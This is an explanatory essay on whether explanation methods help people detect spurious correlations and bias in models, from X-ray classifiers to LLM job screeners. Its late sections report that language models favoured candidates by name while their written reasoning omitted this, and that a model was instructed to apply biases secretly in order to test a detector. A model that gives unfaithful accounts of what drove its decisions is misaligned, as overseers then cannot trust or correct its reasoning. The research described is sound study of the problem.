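In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted flaws that were harder to spot. They trained networks on three tasks: judging a child's stage of bone development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and identifying ten breeds of dog.

The researchers added an artificial signal to the training images of only one class. The signal was a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of all the children who had not yet reached puberty.

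A network trained on such images might still ignore the signal, so the researchers measured how strongly it relied on it. They took images that had no signal and that the network did not assign to the class in question, added the signal, and ran them through the network again. The spurious score is the share that the network now assigned to that class:

score = P( f(x with signal) = c, given that f(x) ≠ c )

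Here f(x) is the network's prediction for image x, and c is the class that had the signal in training. If 90 out of 100 X-rays of older children switch to "pre-puberty" when someone adds the tag, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model spurious, or flawed, if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

They could then compare the heatmaps of flawed and normal models. They used an index of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. As a rule of thumb, they counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results on hand X-rays for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of an image.

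| What the measure tests | Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaw | Flawed model on images with the signal, and an ideal heatmap showing only the signal | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Unknown flaw | Flawed and normal models on images without the signal | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| False alarm | Flawed and normal models on images with the signal | 0.55 | 0.49 |

For a known flaw, a high score is good because it means the heatmap points to the signal. The heatmaps did this fairly well for the tag but not for the blur.

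A high false-alarm score is bad because it means a normal model looks flawed. The normal model's heatmaps often highlighted the tag, even though adding the tag rarely changed its predictions. An engineer who saw a bright spot on the tag could reject a model that did not depend on it.

A high score is also bad when the flaw is unknown, because the flawed model's heatmaps then look normal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps give no warning of the tag or the stripes when the engineer sees only images without them. Their figures support this less clearly than they suggest. A score of 0.39 is weak similarity on their own scale, so the two models' heatmaps did differ. Guided Backprop, another heatmap method, scored 0.75, which fits the conclusion better. Even a visible difference may be of little use, though, because an engineer usually has no normal version of the model to compare it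 with.

The researchers also tried TCAV, which can measure how much a network relies on a chosen concept, such as stripes when recognising a zebra. It detected the tag and the stripes when they tested for those concepts, but it struggled to detect the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, they found no significant difference between the flawed and normal models, so finding the hospital tag with TCAV depended on someone thinking to test for it.

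Influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction, had a similar limitation. For an image with the signal, more of the top-ranked training images for a flawed model also had the signal. To discover the flaw this way, an engineer would have to pick an image with the signal and notice what the top-ranked images had in common with it.

Some methods look for concepts automatically, by cutting images into segments and grouping similar segments. When the researchers tried the segmentation step of one such method, it separated the tag from the rest of the image in only 25% of the examples, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

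### Asking people whether to deploy the model

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to assess models that identified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers divided all the participants at random into two groups and warned only one that a model might rely on spurious signals. Participants saw a model's predictions, either alone or with one of three types of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

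| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants conclusively rejected the flawed models only when they had been warned and were given TCAV explanations.

The explanations had some effect on people who had no warning. Those who saw only predictions gave flawed and normal models the same median rating of 4, while those who also saw heatmaps or TCAV results gave the normal models 4 and the flawed ones 3. This suggests the explanations raised doubts, but a 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop a release. Influence functions seem to have made people more cautious about every model. The warning alone did not help, since people who had it but saw no explanations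 rated the flawed models higher than the normal ones. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, so a one-point difference is not strong evidence.

In an earlier study, described in *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022), 54 people played the part of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% had some experience with machine learning. The participants saw predictions and heatmaps from a normal model and from models with six kinds of fault, and said whether each model was ready for sale. They relied mainly on the predictions instead of the heatmaps, which may help explain why people accept flawed models.

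People can detect some faults from a model's predictions alone. A model that had learned from random labels was right only 11.8% of the time, so people could reject it without a heatmap. But a model that relies on a shortcut can score very well. For one of the faulty models, Adebayo gave each breed its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and bamboo for Yorkshire terriers. That model correctly identified 99.1% of test pictures with the same backgrounds, while the normal model scored 91.0% on ordinary pictures. In the husky experiment, by contrast, the students could see two wrong predictions.

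### Clinicians advised by a biased model

Doctors might do better than these testers, because they know which parts of an X-ray matter for a diagnosis. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They assessed two patients without help, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed six with model predictions, which came from a standard model for three patients and a deliberately biased one for the other three. The researchers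 randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

| Model | Heatmaps | Change from baseline accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard | Yes | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | No | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

According to Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one of the biased models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team meant the heatmaps to be obviously wrong and expected clinicians who saw them to stop relying on the model. The clinicians mostly kept relying on it. Their accuracy fell mainly because they diagnosed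 conditions that the patients did not have.

Clinicians with heatmaps lost 2.3 percentage points less accuracy to the biased models, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps could therefore have slightly increased the loss or prevented more than half of it.

The setting may also have made the bias harder to notice. Each clinician saw only three predictions from a biased model, which is little evidence for working out that it diagnoses pneumonia in every older patient. The study was an online survey, and its participants were younger than average. The researchers noted that other kinds of clinicians might have understood the heatmaps better.

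### Confirming a suspicion and raising one

The three experiments are easier to reconcile if we consider the steps needed for an explanation to expose a shortcut. Someone has to look at a case where the shortcut appears, notice it in the explanation, recognise it as a fault, and decide it is serious enough to reject the model.

The first step can easily fail. A heatmap of an X-ray without a hospital tag cannot highlight the tag. If one image in a hundred has the tag, an engineer who checks 20 random heatmaps has an 82% chance of never seeing it. An engineer who already suspects the tag can go straight to the images that have it. Adebayo and colleagues recommend doing this and making the heatmap for the class that the tag predicts.

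The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study saw heatmaps that showed the problem, so they must have failed at a later step. A clinician who sees a bright patch over a bone has to know that it marks what influenced the model, and then conclude that the model is using the wrong evidence. The husky experiment made this much easier, because snow appeared in many of the pictures, two errors suggested that the classifier relied on it, and the researchers asked directly how the classifier told the animals apart.

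Explanations can therefore help people confirm a flaw they already suspect, but seldom lead them to suspect one. Adebayo and colleagues observe that published successes often involve flaws researchers already knew about or suspected. *Mask of Truth*, a paper on medical images, similarly notes that techniques for detecting bias often look for a single type and depend on prior knowledge of it. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*, a review, accepts that heatmaps sometimes help radiologists find obvious failures, but warns that a plausible heatmap can make them trust a wrong prediction more.

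People can also suspect that a model has a flaw without knowing exactly what it is. The COVID-19 team suspected shortcuts in general, and the heatmaps helped them decide which ones to test by editing images. The participants whom Adebayo and colleagues warned were in a similar position, but they had no way to test their suspicions.

These conclusions rest mostly on images and on explanation methods from 2018 or earlier. Images may be unusually hard, since a reader can recognise a stray word more easily than a blur. Adebayo and colleagues cite a study of text by Bastings and colleagues, who found that the success of feature attribution depended on the task, the dataset and the type of shortcut. The experiments did not test sparse autoencoders or other newer ways of reading a network's activations.

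### When people can read the model itself

Post-hoc explanations may be unfaithful, so people might find mistakes more easily in a glass-box model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model.

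The model came in two versions, one using two inputs and the other eight. Some participants saw the formula, which in both versions added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot, while others saw only the predictions. Everyone saw the same details of each apartment, and the researchers chose apartments for which the two versions almost always gave the same rounded price. Any difference in people's answers therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

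In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input formula understood the model best, as measured by how well they guessed its predictions. However, they did not follow those predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, although most people would have done better by copying the model's answers than by adjusting them.

The researchers had also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it too high because it added the full value of each bathroom without adjusting for the odd combination. People who could see the model's formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, had the same result.

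Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. Another possible cause was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. Participants guessed the model's prediction before giving their own price. Those who saw the two-input formula guessed more accurately than the others, so for the odd apartment they may have started from a number that was too high.

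In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they learned anything about the model. Seeing the formula afterward made no significant difference to how well they corrected the model's mistakes.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, did not ask participants to guess the model's prediction. For the odd apartments, some participants also saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula corrected the model less, as before, so anchoring on that guess could not be the whole cause. With the message, people corrected the model more, and the formula no longer had a significant effect.

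These results support the idea that explanations rarely make people suspicious of a model, since a short warning did so and seeing the formula did not. They do not show that explanations help people confirm a suspicion, because among those who had been warned, people who could see the formula did no better than people who could not. The task also differed from looking for a shortcut, since participants had to notice one bad prediction rather than decide whether to reject the model.

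The researchers themselves benefited from the formula. They invented the odd apartments by reading it and seeing how much it added to the price for extra bathrooms, and they say that detailed debugging would have been harder with a black box. But they were looking for a weakness, unlike the participants, who were trying to price apartments. For people who use a model in their work, the researchers suggest flagging unusual cases, asking for the person's own estimate first, and hiding the formula until someone asks for it. They had not yet tested whether these measures work.

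### A loan model biased against women

Most people already know that a model might discriminate against women, so they may not need a warning to look for it. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) studied how 818 people, mostly non-experts, reacted to explanations of a biased loan model. The model used the applicant's age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. On test data, it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

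Each participant saw seven scenarios. In one, a man and a woman had otherwise identical inputs, but only one of them got the loan. Different groups saw different types of explanation, including charts from LIME and SHAP. After each scenario, participants answered questions about how the model had reached its decision, whether it was fair, and how much they trusted it.

Participants understood the model best with LIME. They understood it much less well with graphs that showed how the prediction changed with each input but left them to work out which inputs mattered. They also perceived less bias with these graphs and trusted the model more. Across the first six groups, people who understood the model better tended to trust it less, with a correlation of −0.28. Perceived bias accounted for nearly all of this link.

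The researchers then tested whether clearer explanations caused the lower trust. When they added explicit numbers to the graphs, comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations, perceived bias rose by 0.22 and trust fell by 0.26. In another comparison, they replaced the biased model with one constrained to approve similar shares of men and women, and of older and younger people. Perceived bias fell by 0.33 standard deviations and trust rose by 0.44. People were therefore responding partly to the model's behaviour, not just to the style of the chart.

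People noticed this flaw without anyone pointing it out, but Kaufman and colleagues asked them in every scenario whether the model included potentially discriminating factors, and the explanations listed sex as an input. The researchers acknowledge that seeing it there may have primed people to expect bias. Some participants considered even the fairer model discriminatory because it had inputs such as sex and age. The task was closer to checking for a known flaw than to discovering an unknown one, so the result does not necessarily contradict the experiments with hospital tags and biased diagnoses. Every group also saw some kind of explanation, so the study does not show how many people would have noticed the bias from the decisions alone.

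Participants' own interests affected their trust more than the explanations did. They trusted the model 1.26 standard deviations more if they expected it to approve them or correctly refuse them. This effect was nearly three times as large as the effect of making the model fairer.

How a developer presents an explanation can also hide bias. Kaufman and colleagues compared two charts of the same biased model, a simplified one and a more complex one that showed extra graphs when people moved the mouse over an input. Participants understood the model about equally well with both, but with the complex chart they perceived less bias (by 0.27 standard deviations) and reported more trust (by 0.20 standard deviations).

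## A health score that predicted cost instead of illness

In the loan experiment, participants could see that the model used the applicant's sex. A model can also be biased when none of its inputs look suspicious. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial health score that did not use patients' race, yet gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients. The bias arose because the developers had trained the score to predict the cost of patients' care instead of how sick they were.

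### Who received extra care

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use risk scores to decide who would benefit most. By industry estimates, they apply these scores to about 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer and colleagues examined one of the most widely used scores at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

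The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured. They had the algorithm's inputs and outputs, knew what its developers had trained it to predict, and could check what happened to the patients. Outside researchers can usually see only a commercial algorithm's outputs. The team had no contact with the manufacturer until they finished their analysis.

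They tested whether patients with the same score had the same outcomes, a property called calibration. A score R is calibrated across race for an outcome Y if

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

which means that, at any given score, the average outcome is the same for Black and White patients. The score failed this test when Y was health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs showed the same pattern. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

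The researchers then simulated a programme without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the share of Black patients above it from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% measures the gap rather than forecasting what a better score would achieve. The simulation used patients' recorded illnesses, which a score has to predict in advance. It also added only Black patients from below the cut-off, although some White patients below it may have been sicker than people in the programme.

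### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

The developers had trained the algorithm to predict a patient's total medical costs for a year from the previous year's insurance claims. The inputs included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race.

When the researchers repeated the calibration test with cost as the outcome, the score nearly passed. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found little sign of bias.

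Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. The difference was still $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. An algorithm that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate how sick Black patients were.

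The study did not establish why less money went to Black patients, but earlier research suggests several reasons. Poorer patients may struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work, even when they have insurance. Trust and discrimination also seem to matter. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

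There were plausible reasons to predict cost. Insurance claims record it precisely, sicker people generally cost more, and the programme was partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries had also judged ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that such programmes do not reduce every kind of cost, because they mainly prevent medical crises while increasing spending on primary care and help at home.

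### Why a feature attribution would have looked innocent

A simplified example shows what an auditor would have seen. Suppose the score predicts next year's cost as $1,000, plus $1,500 for each active illness, plus half of last year's cost. A White patient and a Black patient both have four illnesses, but the Black patient's care cost $1,800 less last year. The table shows how SHAP would explain the two predictions.

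| Input | Average patient | White patient | Black patient | Attribution, White patient | Attribution, Black patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active illnesses | 1 | 4 | 4 | +$4,500 | +$4,500 |
| Last year's cost | $7,000 | $10,000 | $8,200 | +$1,500 | +$600 |
| Predicted cost, and sum of attributions | $6,000 | $12,000 | $11,100 | +$6,000 | +$5,100 |

If the programme accepts patients with a predicted cost of at least $11,500, only the White patient gets in. Yet the attributions are faithful to the model and look reasonable. Race does not appear among them, illness counts equally for both patients, and past spending is a sensible predictor of future spending. Changing the race on a patient's record would not change the prediction.

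The bias comes from using cost to stand for illness. Making the model transparent would not solve this problem, because the formula is already simple enough to read and describes how the inputs lead to a predicted cost.

As with the hospital tags on X-rays, the explanation is more useful for following up a suspicion than for forming one. Someone could find a clue by comparing the attributions of equally sick Black and White patients, since past cost adds $900 less to the Black patient's prediction. But someone who thinks to match patients by illness already suspects that cost is a poor measure of need, and could compare the patients' scores without an explanation.

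Testers could therefore have found the disparity without understanding how the algorithm worked, but only by comparing its scores with patients' health instead of their costs. Knowing that the algorithm predicted cost explained the disparity and suggested how to reduce it.

Developers can also look for this kind of problem before they train a model. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, recommend drawing a diagram of what causes what, including factors missing from the data. For the health score, the diagram would show that race affects access to care, which affects cost. People need to know about these connections to draw the diagram, since the same data can fit many different diagrams.

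### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms in the same way, without using race. One predicted total costs, another predicted the avoidable costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients above the 97th percentile of each score, in data held back from training.

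| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm was best at finding the patients with the highest values of the outcome it was trained to predict, but the differences were modest. The choice of outcome had a much larger effect on who would get help. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group.

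Doctors did not correct much of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, keeping the same enrolment rate at each score, 18.3% would have been Black. The difference was not statistically significant, though the researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

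The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. They kept the existing inputs and training process, so a list of the algorithm's inputs would have looked the same before and after the change. The new target reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

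In 2019 they planned to develop the new target further and include it in a future version of the product. The researchers were unpaid for this work. The 84% reduction came from testing on data, so it does not show how many more Black patients received care.

Obermeyer and colleagues later wrote an *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* for organisations that use such tools. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes their finding that algorithms that predict the wrong target are far more common than algorithms that predict the right target but do so poorly for some groups. They advise organisations to focus on what an algorithm predicts instead of on its inputs. Removing race will not fix an algorithm whose target is a biased proxy, and including race may even make predictions more accurate for everyone when the target is right.

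The choice of inputs can still make a biased target more or less harmful. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) compared a simple model with a complex one that had more inputs, both trained to predict future costs. It used a synthetic version of the hospital's records, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released in that form to protect patients' privacy. The simple model found more of the patients with high medical needs, however many places the programme had. One likely reason is that additional inputs can help a model predict who will receive expensive treatment rather than who needs it. When developers have only a proxy to train on, a model that predicts the proxy less accurately may therefore serve patients better.

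### US rules that look at inputs

In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act about tools, including AI, that support decisions on patient care. It applies to hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding. The Federal Register (2024) cites the study of the health score when discussing which tools the rule covers.

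The rule forbids these organisations from discriminating through such tools. Since May 2025 it has also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce any risk of discrimination. This works well for a tool that uses race directly. HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) gives the example of an equation for kidney function that produced different results depending on whether the doctor selected "Black" or "non-Black". The equation led to fewer Black patients being referred to specialists or put on transplant lists.

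The rule is less suited to a score like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied. The duty to identify risky tools would cover that score because it used age and sex, but a hospital checking its inputs for race would find none. The duty might not cover a similar score that didn't use age, sex or any measure of disability, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply. The Office for Civil Rights suggests testing whether a tool's output varies with its measurement of race, but any tool that doesn't use race as an input passes this test automatically. The office also suggests auditing tools in real use, which could reveal the problem if the auditors compare the scores with patients' health.

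It is uncertain how strictly the government will enforce these duties. Shortly before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reported that HHS had removed several online compliance resources and was reorganising, which made its intentions less clear. In June 2026, HHS said it would keep enforcing the rule's protections against racial discrimination. A court had struck down only the provisions on gender identity.

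In July 2026, however, HHS changed a separate set of regulations, under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. These had also prohibited disparate impact, meaning practices that put people of one race at a disadvantage even without any intent to discriminate. According to LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, HHS didn't invite public comment, and the change took effect immediately. HHS will now enforce Title VI only against intentional discrimination, though it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. That makes Title VI harder to use against a score like this one, where the bias came from a reasonable-looking choice of target and appears to have been unintentional.

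### COMPAS, a score with a secret formula

Teachers of explainable machine learning often illustrate bias detection with bail decisions, as Lakkaraju does in the invented example where race contributes to a defendant's rating. The best-known real case is COMPAS, a commercial score of how likely a defendant is to reoffend, which US courts have used in bail and sentencing decisions. Race was not an input to COMPAS, so an attribution would not have listed it there either.

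In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias because its error rates differed for Black and White defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it had more often rated Black defendants as high risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that Black and White defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, note that a score cannot be calibrated and also have equal error rates for both groups except in special cases, such as when its predictions are perfect.

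Both sides compared scores with outcomes, which they could do without knowing how COMPAS calculated the scores. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), Rudin, Wang and Coker argued that the formula's secrecy was a more basic problem than either side's complaint about fairness. ProPublica had also tested whether race affected the scores, using a statistical model that assumed a straight-line relationship between age and score. Rudin and colleagues partly reconstructed the formula and found that the relationship was probably curved. Once they allowed for this, the scores did not necessarily depend on race. Their reconstruction also cast doubt on the company's description of how the score used age.

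They also found people with low scores for violence despite significant criminal histories. Mistakes in the data could explain some of these low scores, but outsiders could not recalculate them to check. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) lists this difficulty among the main problems with secret scores, along with possible violations of defendants' right to due process. Publishing explanations without the formula would not necessarily help, because a company can make a deliberately discriminatory model produce innocent-looking explanations.

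Publishing the formula would still not show whether COMPAS had the right target. Researchers usually measure reoffending from criminal justice records, and Obermeyer and colleagues point out that recorded crime partly reflects how closely the police watch different groups. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a White person for the same behaviour, a score can be calibrated for recorded reoffending and still overstate the danger Black defendants pose. ProPublica's error rates depend on the same records, so they cannot reveal this bias either.

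## Race and gender bias in language models that screen job applicants

COMPAS and the health score did not receive race as an input, but a language model that screens job applications usually sees the applicant's name, which can suggest race and gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that several leading models favoured Black and female applicants despite instructions not to discriminate. They then edited the internal activations of the models they could download, which removed most of the bias.

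### The same CV under different names

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending them fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes an early experiment in Boston and Chicago in which applicants with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

Karvonen and Marks tested language models for race and gender bias using more than a hundred real CVs from people in information technology. They changed only the personal details, so the same CV could belong to "Tamika Williams (She/her)" or "Todd Baker (He/him)", and asked the model whether to interview the candidate. The qualifications were identical, so a consistent difference in interview rates had to come from the names and pronouns.

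The simple version of the test gave the model a CV and one of four instructions not to discriminate, which ranged from a brief reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fairness. The realistic version added the employer's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and sometimes the job's location. In some tests the researchers also told the model to accept only about the top 10% of candidates.

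The table gives the gaps in interview rates, in percentage points, with Meta as the employer. Each figure is an average over the four instructions. Positive numbers mean the model chose Black candidates more often than White ones, or women more often than men.

| Model | Race gap, simple | Race gap, realistic | Gender gap, simple | Gender gap, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
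| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

An employer who ran only the simple test would have concluded that the instructions worked, except perhaps for GPT-4o, which already favoured women by almost four points.

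### Why the instructions failed in the realistic test

Karvonen and Marks suspected that the models were responding to Meta's statements about welcoming people from all backgrounds. They deleted those statements, but the gaps stayed about the same size. The models also favoured Black and female candidates when the employer was General Motors or Palantir.

The wording of the instruction affected the bias, but not in a way an employer could have predicted. With Mistral, the race gap ranged from 4.1 to 14.9 points across instructions. It was still 13.0 points with the longest one, which explicitly warned against favouring candidates of any race.

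The researchers did not establish why the realistic details had this effect, but the difference in acceptance rates may partly explain it. Mistral accepted about 87% of candidates in the simple test and 40% in the realistic one. A slight preference for one group rarely changes a decision when a model accepts almost everyone, but it can when the model accepts fewer people, because more candidates are then close to the cutoff.

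Another of their results fits this explanation. When they asked three commercial models to write a short justification before deciding, the models accepted most candidates, and the race gap averaged only about 2 points. Telling the models to be highly selective raised the gap to between 6 and 7 points. Selectivity does not explain why the preference exists or why it favours Black and female candidates.

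### What the models wrote about their decisions

A recruiter may not be able to detect the bias by reading a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. Karvonen and Marks examined the reasoning of three commercial models in tests where the decisions were clearly biased. They searched it for words about race and gender and also had GPT-4o review it, but found no justification that mentioned either.

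In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet, which had extra training in reasoning, selected Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 CVs, its decision changed with the candidate's name and pronouns, but this never appeared in its reasoning. One of these CVs described a mostly military career in a dated format. When the candidate was named Tamika Williams, the model listed both points as concerns but judged the skills transferable and accepted the application. When the candidate was named Todd Baker, it gave the same two points as reasons for rejection.

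Either text would look reasonable on its own. Comparing them shows that both are unfaithful, because neither mentions the name or pronouns that changed the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a similar pattern in experiments where researchers nudged models towards wrong answers. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

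Models sometimes mention race or gender in their reasoning. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for influences that a model's reasoning omits. One language model reads some of the applications and proposes features that might matter, such as gender or fluency in Spanish. The system then writes two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without, and compares the decisions of the model being tested. It reports features that significantly affect the decisions but that the model cites in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

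The team applied this method to seven models, using the same set of CVs. Five models favoured women and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names, mostly by 3 to 5 points, without mentioning it in their responses. One also favoured Spanish speakers, although the job did not involve languages. Grok 4.1 Fast was more open than the others, mentioning one race-related feature in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

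To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to apply certain biases secretly, and the search found 85% of them. The search can find only features that the first language model proposes. It is still more reliable than reading the reasoning alone, because the reasoning can omit race even when race affected the decision. Such omissions are also one reason to translate a model's activations into text instead of relying on what the model writes.

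### Finding the direction for race and neutralising it

Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' activations. The activations at one layer of a network are a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If texts about Black and White candidates tend to produce points in different parts of this space, the direction from one group to the other represents race. The test for stripes in a zebra classifier also represents a concept as a direction, but it doesn't change the activations.

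They did this in four steps:

1. They ran short artificial texts about decisions such as hiring and lending through the model, with names or descriptions that signalled different groups. At each layer, they calculated the average activations for each group.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's and divided each number by its standard deviation, so that naturally variable numbers would not dominate. They scaled the result to length 1 to get the direction u.
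3. They measured how far along u each group's average lay and took the midpoint, b.
4. While the model processed a CV, they moved every activation v to the midpoint along u.

The formula for the last step is

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where v · u is the activation's position along the direction. The researchers applied this for both race and gender, at every layer and for every piece of text the model read.

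Suppose a layer had only two numbers and the first represented race, with an average of 5 for one group and 3 for the other. Setting the first number to the midpoint, 4, would change the activations (4.8, 2) and (3.1, 2) to (4, 2). Later layers could no longer use the first number to tell the candidates apart, but the second, which might represent experience, would stay the same.

Setting the position to zero would have been simpler. However, when the researchers tried this, the Gemma-3 models stopped giving valid answers.

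### What the edit changed

The edit requires access to the activations, so the researchers could test it only on the four open-weight models, which anyone can download. The table shows the average gaps in the realistic test with Meta, and the scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Model | Race gap before | Race gap after | Gender gap before | Gender gap after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
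|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 73.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 75.7% | 75.2% |

Some gaps were larger than the averages. The edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points with one of the four instructions, and favoured men by 3.2 points with another.

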